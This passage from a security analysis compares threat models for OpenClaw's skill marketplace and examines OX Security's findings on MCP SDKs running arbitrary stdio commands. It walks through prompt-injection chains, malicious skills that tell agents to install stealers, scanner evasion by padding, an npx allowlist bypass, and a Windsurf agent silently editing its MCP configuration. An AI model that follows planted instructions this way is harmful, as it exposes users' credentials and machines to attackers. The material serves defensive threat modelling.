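The project's list of six data flows gives a better picture of these boundaries than the diagram does. The diagram stacks them in one column, with the chat apps at the top, ClawHub at the bottom and every arrow pointing down, which could suggest that an attacker has to get through all five. In the list, messages go from a chat app to the gateway, which is OpenClaw's program for logins and routing, then to the agent and on to its tools. The agent also sends requests to the web and answers to the chat app. The remaining flow runs from ClawHub directly to the agent, and its only listed protection is moderation and scanning.

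The list omits the flow of a fetched web page back to the agent, although one of the project's three attack chains depends on it. MCP servers are in scope but do not appear in any of the flows or numbered threats.

Each of the 22 numbered threats is listed with an ATLAS number, the affected components, the current controls, the remaining risk and a recommendation. For the malicious skill threat, T-PERSIST-001, the February version lists two controls, a minimum age for the publisher's GitHub account and a keyword filter. It rates the remaining risk "Critical" because nothing confines a skill once it runs and few people review skills beforehand.

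The project then rates 13 of the 22 threats for likelihood and impact, derives a risk level and assigns a priority, where P0 means immediate. Some of the results are hard to reproduce:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk level | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill harvests credentials (T-EXFIL-003) | Medium | Critical | Critical | P0 |
| An attacker runs commands on the computer (T-IMPACT-001) | Medium | Critical | High | P1 |
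| An attacker uses up credit or computing power (T-IMPACT-002) | High | Medium | High | P1 |
| A skill evades moderation (T-EVADE-001) | High | Medium | Medium | P2 |

The top two rows have the same likelihood and impact but different risk levels, and so do the bottom two. OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* defines a medium likelihood with a critical impact as High, so credential harvesting should be rated High. The guide reserves Critical for threats such as full system compromise, and running commands on someone's computer fits that description well. The maintainers may have had good reasons for these ratings, but they did not write them down, so another engineer couldn't apply the matrix to a new threat and expect to reach the same rating as they would.

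#### The chain for a malicious skill

The project's first attack chain is the path under comparison:

- publish a malicious skill → evade moderation → harvest credentials

The chain leaves out several steps. Someone has to install the skill, the agent has to load it, and the stolen credentials have to leave the computer. A control could be added at each step. The project lists data leaving through the agent's web-fetching tool as a threat and recommends limiting that tool to a list of permitted addresses. But the list would not stop a script inside a skill, which can open its own network connection.

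The "Medium" likelihood for credential harvesting is also ambiguous. If it is the likelihood once a malicious skill is running with the agent's privileges, it is far too low, since the credentials are in readable files. If it covers the whole path from publication onwards, it includes the difficulty of getting past moderation, which has a separate row, so multiplying the two rows would count that difficulty twice.

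Recommendation R-002 is to confine skills in a sandbox, and the project links it to both the malicious skill and the credential theft. A sandbox that blocked access to the credential files and the network would break the attack path however the skill got through moderation. R-005, encrypting tokens on disk, is weaker against this attacker because the agent must be able to decrypt its own tokens, and a skill with the same privileges can probably do so too.

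### MITRE's four incidents

MITRE (2026) started instead from attacks that researchers had already carried out. It mapped four of them to ATLAS techniques and published each as a numbered case.

| Case | Date | How the attack went |
|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0048 | 25 January | A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read credentials from the configuration file and, by chatting with the agent, gained full control of its container |
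| AML.CS0049 | 26 January | Researchers published a skill with a hidden prompt that led to code running on the user's computer |
| AML.CS0050 | 1 February | A user clicked a link, and the web page connected to the local gateway, switched off confirmations, left the sandbox and ran commands |
| AML.CS0051 | 3 February | A web page imitated OpenClaw's control markers, got the agent to run a script, and planted lasting instructions through which the attacker could send further commands |

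MITRE then combined the four cases into an attack graph and looked for recurring techniques. The most common were prompt injection, getting the agent to call a tool, and changing the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such techniques chokepoints.

This stretches the term, because nobody has a single fix for prompt injection that would break every path that uses it. Blocking configuration changes looks more promising, because ordinary code can refuse them. But MITRE's table lists the mitigation for both that technique and sandbox escape as "Still Under Investigation". The sample is also small, and MITRE chose its four cases because researchers had reported them, so they are good evidence that a path works but not of how often attackers use it.

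Starting from incidents exposed an error in the project's threat model. The project rates the remaining risk of configuration tampering (T-PERSIST-003) as medium because it "requires local access". On 1 February, three days before the date on that document, a researcher had changed the configuration from a web page. The same reason still appeared in September, in OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*. It would be wrong even if that hole were closed, because an attacker who controls the agent through injected text can already act locally.

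The project leaves out how the researchers made their malicious skill look trustworthy. According to MITRE, they exploited flaws in the marketplace's programming interface, and the skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. This belongs in the missing installation step, because a user who sees thousands of downloads may not check the skill further. MITRE also notes that skills can write directly to the agent's permanent memory, so deleting a skill may leave its instructions behind.

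MITRE's recommended defence against malicious skills is to restrict what the agent's tools may do. Its investigation identifies the problems but doesn't rank them, discuss ClawHub's checks or point to any code, so a maintainer who read nothing else wouldn't know which files to look at.

### Huang's seven layers

*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applies MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The analyst asks what could go wrong in each layer in turn.

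Huang finds 39 threats this way, gives each a severity and ties nearly all of them to a file or folder in OpenClaw's source code. Reading the source also let Huang report correctly that the pairing codes used to add new devices and contacts expire after an hour. OpenClaw's *Threat Model (MITRE ATLAS)* (2026) gave 30 seconds, and the error was still there in mid-March. The maintainers later corrected the window to an hour for chat contacts and five minutes for devices. They left the remaining risk at "Medium", although an attacker had up to 120 times as long to intercept a code as the document had stated.

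Huang lists the malicious skill in two layers. In data operations it is "Skill Code Injection", rated Critical and tied to the program that scans skills before OpenClaw loads them. In the agent ecosystem it is "Skill Registry Poisoning", rated Medium and tied to the command that installs skills. These are two steps of one attack, but a team that sorted the list by severity could postpone work on the marketplace without noticing that a poisoned marketplace leads directly to a Critical threat. Huang lists the unencrypted credentials as a third entry and treats them as a problem of file permissions, but file permissions don't protect credentials from a skill that runs as the same user.

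He connects threats across layers only once, in an example that doesn't involve a skill. The attacker starts at an exposed gateway, reads stored conversations, uses them to manipulate the agent, and spreads to other agents.

His mitigations need checking before anyone relies on them, because he mixes existing controls and proposals in the same paragraph. For example, the scanner already exists, but skill signing "should be implemented". He also lists an encrypted session store as a defence against his attack chain, although his entry on stored conversations doesn't mention encryption.

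### A skill without malicious code

The three analyses cover the steps of the path unevenly:

| Step | OpenClaw | MITRE | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and pass the checks | Two threats, at the start of a chain | Case AML.CS0049, without the checks | Registry poisoning, Medium |
| Get someone to install it | Missing | False signs of trust | Advice to use trusted sources |
| Run with the agent's privileges | Noted as the remaining risk | Noted, with permission limits as the defence | Skill code injection, Critical |
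| Read credentials | Critical, P0 | Two techniques | Separate entries on files and keys |
| Send them out | Missing from the chain | A technique of its own | Mentioned as a possible result |

Trend Micro documented a real case that tests these threat models, in which a skill's SKILL.md file contained instructions to install a program called OpenClawCLI from a web address before use. The agent visited the site, fetched the installation instructions and could carry them out. The program stole documents and the contents of password stores. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, had labelled the skill as benign. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped, while GPT-4o either installed the program silently or prompted the user.

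This skill contains no malicious code. The project defines the threat as a skill "with hidden malicious code", and its attack chain has no step in which the agent reads an instruction and follows it. Huang's scanner looks for lines that run commands, or that read environment variables and use the network, so it would flag nothing here. MITRE comes closest to covering this skill, because its case relied on a hidden prompt and it notes that a malicious skill can simply "ask" the system to act against itself.

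The language model is therefore a control on this path, but none of the three analyses lists it as one. Its strength depends on which model the user chooses, and neither ClawHub nor the skill's publisher can know that. Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o are both old, and current models probably resist this trick more often. A cautious threat modeller would still assume that some users run cheap or outdated models.

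Code can also run before the agent reads anything. In February, OpenClaw fixed a flaw that let packages run scripts during plugin installation. Attackers could have used the flaw to deliver the same family of stealer without depending on the agent's decision.

### Testing the labels

The project gives every threat an ATLAS number, and several of the choices are odd. It classifies command execution on the user's computer as AML.T0031, "Erode AI Model Integrity". In ATLAS that technique means degrading a model's performance with adversarial inputs, but an attacker who deletes a user's files through OpenClaw leaves the language model unchanged. The project also assigns this number to using up credit and sending offensive messages.

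| Threat | The project's label | A closer label in MITRE's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands | Erode AI Model Integrity | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Stealing tokens from files | AI Model Inference API Access | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| Tampering with the configuration | Supply Chain: Data | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| A skill harvesting credentials | Collection | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting |
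| Publishing a malicious skill | Supply Chain: AI Software | The same |

"Collection" is the name of a tactic, so listing it as a technique adds nothing to the heading above it. The malicious skill is labelled correctly, and MITRE chose the same label.

The wrong labels probably did little harm inside the project, because the maintainers set priorities without them. They matter to outsiders who look up a label's number to find related incidents and defences. Someone who looked up AML.T0031, for example, would get advice on protecting a model's accuracy. The project can hardly have known all the better labels on 4 February, because MITRE announced seven new techniques five days later, but the mapping was still unchanged in late November.

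MITRE calls the seven techniques unique to OpenClaw but also finds that attackers or researchers had demonstrated all the techniques elsewhere. These claims can hardly both be true as written, though MITRE may mean that it first recorded the seven while studying OpenClaw. Its table also includes compromised language models and destroyed data, neither of which was part of the four incidents, so part of the table is a forecast.

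### ClawHub's checks

ClawHub is the only barrier between a stranger and the agent on this path, and at first it was very weak. The filter in the February version searched for words such as "stealer", "password" and "wallet" in a skill's name, summary, metadata and file paths, but did not check its code. A malicious skill could evade the filter by leaving such words out of those fields, while a legitimate password manager would have triggered it. The project itself rated the filter "Low - Easily bypassed".

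The first big improvement was scanning skills with VirusTotal. OpenClaw announced that ClawHub now packed every new skill into an archive, computed its hash and looked it up in VirusTotal. If there was no match, ClawHub uploaded the whole archive, and a language model described what the skill did. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw conceded in the announcement that a skill written in plain language to misuse the agent would not match any virus signature.

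Unit 42 looked at how well this worked between February and May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for traders and sent the agent to a page with a command that installed data-stealing malware, a trick that more than 300 skills had used in the February wave. ClawHub had passed one of these two skills and given no verdict on the other.

A third skill had its malicious command at the start of a README file, followed by 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip very large files. ClawHub's 50-megabyte limit on bundles stops anyone from exhausting the server, which is why the project rates it as highly effective, but it still allows files large enough for scanners to skip. JFrog, another security company, had disclosed the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

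The other two skills did not steal credentials. The first answered questions about banks and brokers with links that earned its publisher a commission. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency for a token launch so that the operator could buy first and sell to later buyers. None of the three threat models has an entry for an agent that gives its owner dishonest advice or joins a fraud. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

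ClawHub has since added more checks. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes them as they stood in late November. Two scanners, SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, pass their findings to ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system. ClawScan checks whether a skill's name, stated purpose and requested access fit its contents. A skill's risk level describes how much power it has, and its status indicates what the user should do. A tool that publishes blog posts needs access to an account, so it may receive a "Review" status and a medium risk level even if it isn't malicious.

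A.I.G could not inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub sensibly rejects any skill that contains one until Tencent ships a fix. The rule inconveniences some honest publishers, but it doesn't rely on anyone recognising an attack. A similar rule for files too large to scan would have stopped the padded README.

### From February to November

The OpenClaw project calls its threat model a living document, and the revisions show which findings the project acted on. *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is the late November version.

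| Item | February version | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on skills | Keyword filter | Code patterns, review by a language model, VirusTotal |
| R-001, finish VirusTotal scanning | P0 | Gone from the list |
| R-002, sandbox for skills | P0 | P0 |
| R-003, check the output before sensitive actions | P0 | P0 |
| R-004, limit messages per sender | P1 | P1 |
| R-008, verify senders' identities | P2 | Core part done, adoption by each channel still to come |
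| Threats in the catalogue | 22 | The same 22 |
| Ratings in the matrix | 13 | The same 13 |
| Out of scope | Nothing | A list in a separate file |

The early version was out of date almost from the start. It listed VirusTotal scanning as "coming soon", but Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* on 9 February that the scanning was already running. In May, one of the project's documentation sites still had the old wording under the date of 4 February. Somebody had later corrected the pairing times, so the date did not show which parts were current.

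By July the maintainers had removed R-001 and described the new checks. VirusTotal's status has since become uncertain again. According to the threat model as of late November, VirusTotal is connected to publishing if the operator supplies a key. ClawHub's page on its audits no longer lists it as a component, though an earlier version did. In June ClawHub was already treating VirusTotal's results as supporting data that did not replace its own review. The project does not seem to have announced a removal, so either the threat model or the audit page is probably out of date.

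OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* of July lowered the remaining risk of a malicious skill from Critical to High because of the new checks, but its matrix kept the risk at Critical. The document therefore contradicts itself, though the higher rating is defensible because five bad skills had just got through. The remaining risk of credential theft by a skill stayed Critical throughout because skills run with the agent's privileges, as OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* explains.

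A sandbox for skills has been an "immediate" task for almost ten months. Meanwhile the maintainers completed the core of R-008, a P2 task to check senders' identities, against a threat they considered unlikely. Checking identities is a contained change, while a sandbox affects every skill that needs files, credentials or a network connection, including many legitimate ones. The project now runs the agent's commands in a Docker container by default, which should confine some of what a skill does, but it still lists the missing isolation of skills as a known gap. A skill's instructions still reach an agent that holds the user's credentials and can send messages.

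None of the recommendations has an owner or a date in either version, and only R-008 includes what is finished and what remains. OpenClaw asks outside contributors to be more specific. Its guide prefers "per-sender rate limiting of 10 messages/minute at the gateway" to "implement rate limiting", but R-004 reads "Implement per-sender rate limiting", with no number or location. The project's circumstances explain some of these gaps. Its security policy describes it as a labour of love with no budget for paid reports, and it is hard to give volunteers deadlines.

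### Fixes that never reached the threat model

The repositories record more security work than the threat model does. OpenClaw (2026) set up a separate repository on 6 February to hold the threat model as a data file. After reading the code, the contributor thebenignhacker proposed eight more threats for it in *Add credential, supply chain, and TOCTOU threat entries from security audit*. Developers had already merged fixes for six of them into OpenClaw.

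Three of those fixes bear on stolen credentials or malicious skills:

- Change 9858 stopped the gateway from revealing stored credentials to anyone who connected to it.
- Change 10528 stopped packages from running their own scripts during plugin installation.
- Change 9806 added the scanning of skill code that Huang describes.

All three are specific, and anyone can look up what changed. But none of the six fixes implements any of the ten recommendations in the project's summary table. The fixes came from an audit that ran alongside the threat model, so the official list of priorities had little influence on that month's most traceable security work.

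The proposal to record the eight new threats was still open in April, and in late November the catalogue had none of them. A newcomer who read the catalogue would not learn that installation scripts could once be used in an attack, and so might not notice if a later change made this possible again. Two of the eight threats were unfixed when the contributor wrote the proposal. One of these, the lack of any limit on requests to the gateway, overlaps with R-004.

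### What the project counts as a vulnerability

The February version stated that nothing was out of scope, but OpenClaw's security policy at the time excluded "Prompt injection attacks" without qualification. By March, the policy had narrowed this exclusion to attacks that consist only of prompt injection and bypass no boundary. The November version resolved the contradiction by referring readers to the policy's list of exclusions, which still includes the narrower one.

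The exclusion applies only to vulnerability reports. Prompt injection is still in the threat model, where direct prompt injection is a P0 threat. A small project has good reason to separate the two, because anyone can get some language model to misbehave, the maintainers can't fix the model, and a flood of such reports would make it hard to find the ones they can act on.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a boundary. In the project's third attack chain, the agent fetches a web page containing planted instructions, follows them, and sends the user's data to an outside address. OpenClaw blocks requests to internal networks but permits arbitrary external ones, so the chain bypasses no control. If a researcher demonstrated it exactly as the project describes it, the project would probably close the report.

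Extensions raise the same problem. OpenClaw runs plugins inside its own process, and GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a copy of a security advisory, records that the project treats them as trusted code, so the design allows an installed plugin to run commands. Skills run differently, but once installed they also have the agent's privileges, with no security boundary to contain them. Users can report a malicious skill to ClawHub, which may remove it, but the project doesn't count the skill's theft of credentials as a flaw in OpenClaw. If the sandbox from R-002 were in place, a skill would have to escape it to reach the credentials, and that escape would be a vulnerability for the maintainers to fix.

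## Command execution through the MCP software development kits

OpenClaw's maintainers treat an installed plugin as trusted code, so they do not count its ability to run commands as a flaw. The developers of MCP take a similar view of their SDKs. The security company OX Security challenged that view in April 2026 in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. It reported that the official SDKs run any command in their configuration, and that outsiders could write the configuration in many products built on them. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the SDKs were working as intended.

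### How a client starts a local server

An MCP client is the part of an agent that connects to MCP servers. It contacts a remote server over the web, but it has to start a local server as a program on the same computer. The two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output, the channels any program can use to read and write text. This method is called stdio in MCP.

Suppose a developer at the ticket company wants the agent to look up bookings. The developer adds an entry to a configuration file that names a program, such as Python, and its arguments, such as the file that contains the bookings server. The entry can also set a working directory and environment variables. The launch then has four steps:

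1. The client reads the entry and passes it to the SDK.
2. The SDK asks the operating system to start the program, normally with the client's own account and permissions.
3. The client sends the program a message and waits for an answer.
4. If the program answers as an MCP server should, the agent can use its tools. Otherwise the client reports an error.

The program is already running by the third step. If the entry contains a command that deletes files, the command will delete them before the client reports that the server failed to start.

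The client has to start a program to find out whether it answers, so it can't do the check first. Any safeguard therefore has to examine the command before the launch, and the SDKs leave that to the developer. Cantina, another security company, traced the code in the official Python and TypeScript SDKs and found that both pass the configured command to the operating system. The TypeScript SDK does this without a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, so an attacker can't hide a second command in an argument for the shell to run, but can still choose the program.

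Under the current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), clients should also restart a server that exits unexpectedly. A client that does so might run a harmful command more than once.

### Who can write the configuration

The launcher exists to run programs, so the danger depends on who chooses the program.

| Who writes the command | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
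| The developer, in the source code | The bookings server | Nothing new, because anyone who can change the source code can already run code |
| A user, on their own computer | A new server for a coding agent | Nothing directly, but an attacker can trick the user into adding a harmful entry |
| A visitor to a web application | A form for connecting "your own tools" | Commands run on the company's server |
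| The agent | An edit to its own configuration file | Commands run on the developer's laptop for whoever wrote the text the agent read |

The SDK cannot distinguish these cases, because it receives the command as plain text with no record of who wrote it.

Cantina lists three conditions for an attack. A product must accept launch settings, untrusted input must be able to reach those settings, and the client must run the result with privileges useful to the attacker. The attacker does not always need to control the command. If the developer has fixed it as "run server.py with Python" but the attacker can set the working directory, Python will run whichever server.py is in the folder the attacker chose.

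### OX Security's findings

The research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users set up an MCP server by typing a command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the researchers found that the host ran any command they typed, although the MCP server then failed to start. They first suspected LangChain, the library that connected GPT Researcher to MCP, but traced the behaviour to the official SDK underneath. LangChain and Anthropic both told them the behaviour was expected.

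OX later made more than 30 disclosures, which led to more than ten CVE numbers, and ran commands on six live platforms. Its published list covers ten products and rates nine of the flaws critical and one high. Attackers need no login for four of the products. A fifth, Bisheng, requires an account, but anyone can register.

SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reported that developers had patched more than ten vulnerabilities. OX's list marks only three as patched, in LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. It marks six as reported and one as having a warning. Two unrelated products on the list share a CVE number, probably by mistake.

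OX also submitted a malicious trial entry to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. This is good evidence that marketplaces vet submissions poorly, but it has little to do with the SDK's launcher, because a malicious server runs the attacker's code once a developer installs it, even if the launch command is fixed and correct.

### Four routes to the launcher

OX Security's technical account describes four products in which the researchers reached the launcher by different routes.

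#### Letta

Letta runs a platform for agents with long-term memory. Logged-in users could connect an MCP server through Letta's website, which offered only connection types for remote servers. The researchers read Letta's source code and found that the platform also accepted stdio. They pressed "Test connection", intercepted the request, changed the connection type to stdio and added a command, which Letta's production server ran.

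OX describes this as a simulated man-in-the-middle attack, but an attacker can carry it out by altering requests from their own browser, without intercepting another user's traffic. Removing the stdio option from the web page therefore does not disable it. Letta's server would have had to reject stdio. OX lists the same kind of substitution in DocsGPT, whose developers have patched it.

#### LangFlow

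LangFlow, an open-source framework owned by IBM, offered stdio on its settings page. Its developers intended people to run it locally, but OX used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and found more than 915 copies on the public internet.

LangFlow gave any visitor a session token without requiring a login. An attacker could request a token, send a configuration containing a command, and take over the machine. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out, but any legitimate user could still have run commands. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

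#### Flowise

Flowise's developers, who make another platform for building agents, had anticipated the problem. They allowed only certain programs to run and removed special characters from the input. One allowed program was npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages and which many MCP servers need. But npx has an option that runs any text it is given as a command, and OX used this option to get past both checks in one step.

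Flowise's allowlist restricted which program could run, but the danger was in the arguments passed to it. The allowlist in Upsonic, an agent framework, failed in the same way. Blocking that one option would not be enough, because npx could still download and run a package that the attacker had published. Hirschberg (2026) remarks in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* that running arbitrary packages is the purpose of npx. Cantina recommends a catalogue of approved servers instead. The user picks a server by name, and the application supplies the whole command.

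#### Windsurf

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in agent, and the agent can edit the editor's MCP configuration file. In OX's demonstration, a developer visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf itself requests the site, it receives different content, which includes a malicious instruction. The agent then adds an MCP server to the configuration file without showing the developer the change, and Windsurf starts the "server" immediately:

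- website → agent → configuration file → SDK → command on the laptop

OX calls this attack zero-click because the developer approves nothing, but the developer still has to visit the site and copy the prompt. OX also considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI vulnerable, but only Windsurf required no user interaction. Cursor had a similar flaw, which its developers fixed by blocking the agent from writing such files without approval. An attacker can also register an MCP server by planting a file in a repository.

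### The estimate of 200,000 servers

OX's headline figure is "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers found 7,000 servers on public addresses with stdio active and extrapolated the total from them. That implies about 28 unseen servers for every one they found. OX does not explain this ratio in its summary or its technical account.

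Not all of the 7,000 are known to be vulnerable either. A stdio server does not listen on the network, so an outside scan can only detect the application around it. If that application runs only commands its developer set in advance, an outsider can't exploit it. The 915 copies of LangFlow are better evidence, because OX had shown that LangFlow accepted commands from outsiders. But that count covers reachable copies and doesn't show how many were successfully attacked.

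OX also cites 150 million downloads. A CI pipeline may download the same package every time it runs, so this figure can't be converted into a number of systems or people.

### The dispute over the fix

OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs so that the products built on them would inherit the protection. OX argues that nobody can expect tens of thousands of developers, who are not security engineers, to find and fix the problem individually. The Flowise case supports this argument, because its developers knew about the risk and their defence still failed.

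Anthropic declined, and ITPro quotes its statement that the behaviour "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That is a reasonable answer for a coding agent that asks before editing its configuration, but Windsurf did not ask. In LangFlow, the attacker wrote the command, so asking for permission would not have helped. OX also reports that Anthropic considers stdio a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking input. After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security policy to recommend caution with stdio adapters.

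Other developers took the same position. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes LangChain as saying that the application's author is responsible for untrusted input, and FastMCP, an MCP framework, as saying that stdio starts a program by design. The Gemini-CLI team called this behaviour a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, gives the argument for leaving the protocol alone, which is that a universal standard should not limit what developers can build.

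Hirschberg, the chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, accepts that OX found real bugs in individual products but rejects the claim that MCP has a special flaw. Many developer tools run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, a notebook program popular with data scientists, has done so since about 2015. He thinks the useful comparison is how firmly each tool asks for approval:

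| Tool | Approval before a command runs | Hirschberg's rating |
|---|---|---|
| direnv, which loads settings for a folder | The user approves the file's exact contents, and again after any edit | Strong |
| VS Code tasks | The user trusts the folder once | Medium |
| MCP in Claude Desktop and Cursor | The user approves each server and restarts the client | Medium |
| npm install scripts | None unless the user turns scripts off | Weak |
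| Dev Container start-up commands | None | None |

Hirschberg suggests that MCP could adopt direnv's method. This would probably have blocked the Windsurf attack, because the agent's edit would have triggered a new request for approval. It would not have helped LangFlow, where the command arrived in a web request. Hirschberg's examples are all files on a developer's machine, so his comparison is less convincing for web platforms.

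For those he relies on a distinction from Git. Git runs scripts from a "hooks" folder, which nobody considers a vulnerability. In 2024, however, a flaw let a malicious repository write into that folder while someone was copying the repository, and that was a serious vulnerability. Cantina makes the same distinction, although it also calls the problem architectural. In its view, any product that lets untrusted input shape a local server's configuration creates a path to code execution.

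Hirschberg agrees with OX that agents make the old pattern more dangerous. Developers of these tools assumed a person would look at a configuration file before anything ran it, but an agent can now write the file after reading a web page.

OX has proposed several changes, and they would have affected the four attacks differently:

| Proposed change | Likely effect on the four attacks | Main weakness |
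|---|---|---|
| A flag that the developer must set to permit arbitrary commands | Might have stopped the attack on Letta, whose website did not offer stdio | LangFlow, Flowise and Windsurf supported custom servers, so their developers would have set it |
| An allowlist of commands in the SDK | Would have blocked the crudest commands | Fails as Flowise's did unless it also covers arguments |
| Launching only servers described in a manifest | Would have blocked free-form commands, provided the attacker could not add a manifest | Breaks existing set-ups, and a malicious server can have a manifest too |
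| A sandbox around the launched program | The commands would have run but reached less | Many local servers need the user's files, so they need exceptions |

OX's sample code for the flag sets it on a fixed, harmless command. If every developer had to set it even for commands like that, they would soon copy the line without thinking. A flag that applied only to commands assembled at run time would be more informative, but the SDK can't recognise those commands by itself. The manifest would do the most to stop these attacks, but it would also most disrupt developers whose configurations already work.

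Anthropic was also no longer the only party that could make the change, because it had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, four months before OX published its research.

### The project's trust model and consent rule

The MCP project had addressed a related problem nine months earlier. On 22 July 2025, Delimarsky (2025) set out a consent rule, SEP-1024, in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*. The rule, now final, covers "one-click" installation, in which a client configures and starts a local server from a link or button. Before running anything, the client must show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous, and get the user's approval. The user must also be able to cancel.

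SEP-1024 would not have stopped any of the four attacks. On Letta, LangFlow and Flowise, the attacker was the user and would have approved the command. In Windsurf, the agent edited a file without anyone clicking an installation link. Where the rule does apply, it relies on users to recognise a dangerous command. Delimarsky lists mistaken approval as a remaining risk, and Anthropic's test of human approval suggests this risk is large.

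The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* repeats the consent requirement as a "must" but lists sandboxing local servers only as a "should". A client can therefore follow the mandatory rules and still give every local server the user's full permissions.

The guidance also states that stdio "is not inherently vulnerable", but warns about proxies, which here are separate services that start local servers on a client's behalf. An attacker who can run code in a web-based client can steal its token for the proxy and use it to make the proxy start any program. A similar attack on LangFlow was easier because LangFlow gave the token to anyone who requested it.

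The Model Context Protocol project's security policy states that the SDK does not protect a client and a local server from each other. A malicious server can already run code because the client has started it, and a malicious client already controls the server's process. The project therefore rejects vulnerability reports in which one can only crash or block the other. It still accepts reports about sandbox escapes and about SDK code that an attacker can reach through a remote connection. Because the SDK's "stdio transport is not a sandbox," anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce the separation themselves.

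This part of the policy covers what the two programs can do to each other after the launch, whereas OX's complaint is about who chooses which program is launched. The maintainers were aware of the danger. Cantina quotes notes from their meeting on 31 March 2026, about two weeks before OX published, that describe stdio as "arbitrary local binary execution".

### Twelve categories of MCP threat

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had already approved a threat model for MCP in January. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts 34 threats into twelve categories and ranks them by how specific they are to MCP. Seven arise from MCP's own design, eight are familiar threats that MCP changes or amplifies, and 19 are conventional. The conventional group includes command injection and malicious command execution, which supports Hirschberg's view that the pattern is an old one.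 One of the paper's three editors works for Anthropic.

The last column below applies the categories to OX's findings.

| Category | Example of a threat | In OX's findings |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Authentication and identity | Stolen tokens | LangFlow gave a token to any visitor |
| T2 Access control | Excessive permissions | Any logged-in Letta user could run commands |
| T3 Input validation | Command injection | Flowise permitted npx without restricting its arguments |
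| T4 Boundary between data and instructions | Prompt injection | Windsurf's agent followed text from a website |
| T5 Data protection | Data theft | A launched program could read keys and chat histories |
| T6 Integrity checks | Servers with misleading names | Nine marketplaces accepted a malicious entry |
| T7 Session and transport security | Interception of messages | Not needed, because attackers altered their own requests |
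| T8 Network exposure and isolation | Malicious command execution | More than 915 copies of LangFlow were on the public internet |
| T9 Trust boundaries and privileges | Users who approve everything | Windsurf's agent could write the file that starts programs |
| T10 Resource limits | Running up the victim's bill | Not part of these attacks |
| T11 Supply chain | Unauthorised MCP servers | Many products inherited the launcher from the same SDKs |
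| T12 Logging | Hidden agent activity | A successful attack could look like a server that failed to start |

The attack path in LangFlow depends on weaknesses in at least T1, T3 and T8. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would have blocked strangers on the internet.

The Coalition also describes three ways to deploy MCP. In the "all-local" pattern, the client and server run on the same computer. In the other two, the client connects over the web to a server used by one customer or by many. The Coalition calls for running local servers in a sandbox and recommends stdio for them because it prevents a type of attack from web pages. It considers the all-local pattern suitable for development and personal use.

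A platform such as Letta fits two of these descriptions. When it launches a stdio server, the client and server are on one machine, as in the all-local pattern, but its users are strangers to one another, as in a shared cloud service. An analyst who looked up only the all-local pattern would find advice written for a laptop with one trusted user.

### Changes since April

The first new specification after OX's report came out on 28 July 2026. None of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026) restricts which commands a client may run. One change removes the opening handshake between client and server. Servers must now answer a new request for the versions and features they support, but the client still has to start a local program before it can send that request.

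The Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November schedules the next release for 30 March 2027, instead of December 2026. The maintainers plan to use HTTP for local servers too, but the client will still start each server as a separate program. Their security priorities are agents' identities and the permissions users give agents. The roadmap does not mention restricting commands, though it allows for work it does not list. The project's Security Interest Group lists isolating stdio programs as a topic it shares with the transports working group.

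Until the SDKs change, companies that build on them have to block this route to command execution in their own products. If the ticket company lets theatres connect their own tools, it should offer a catalogue of approved servers and keep each command, with its arguments and pinned version, in its own code. Its server should also reject any web request that specifies stdio, even if no page offers that option. On the developers' laptops, the agent should need approval before writing to an MCP configuration file.

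The company can test the web part by altering a "Test connection" request to specify stdio and a harmless command that creates an empty file, then checking the server for that file. An error message does not show whether the command ran, because GPT Researcher returned one even after running the command.

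## Plugins and skills that change after review

A company can keep a catalogue of approved plugins and skills, as it can for MCP servers. Each approval covers the files as they were when somebody reviewed them. The agent may keep using the plugin or skill for months, and in that time the files and the web pages they link to can change.

Programmers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks something, an attacker changes it, and the program then uses it as if it were unchanged. In ordinary programs the gap between the check and the use is often a fraction of a second, but for a skill it can be half a year.

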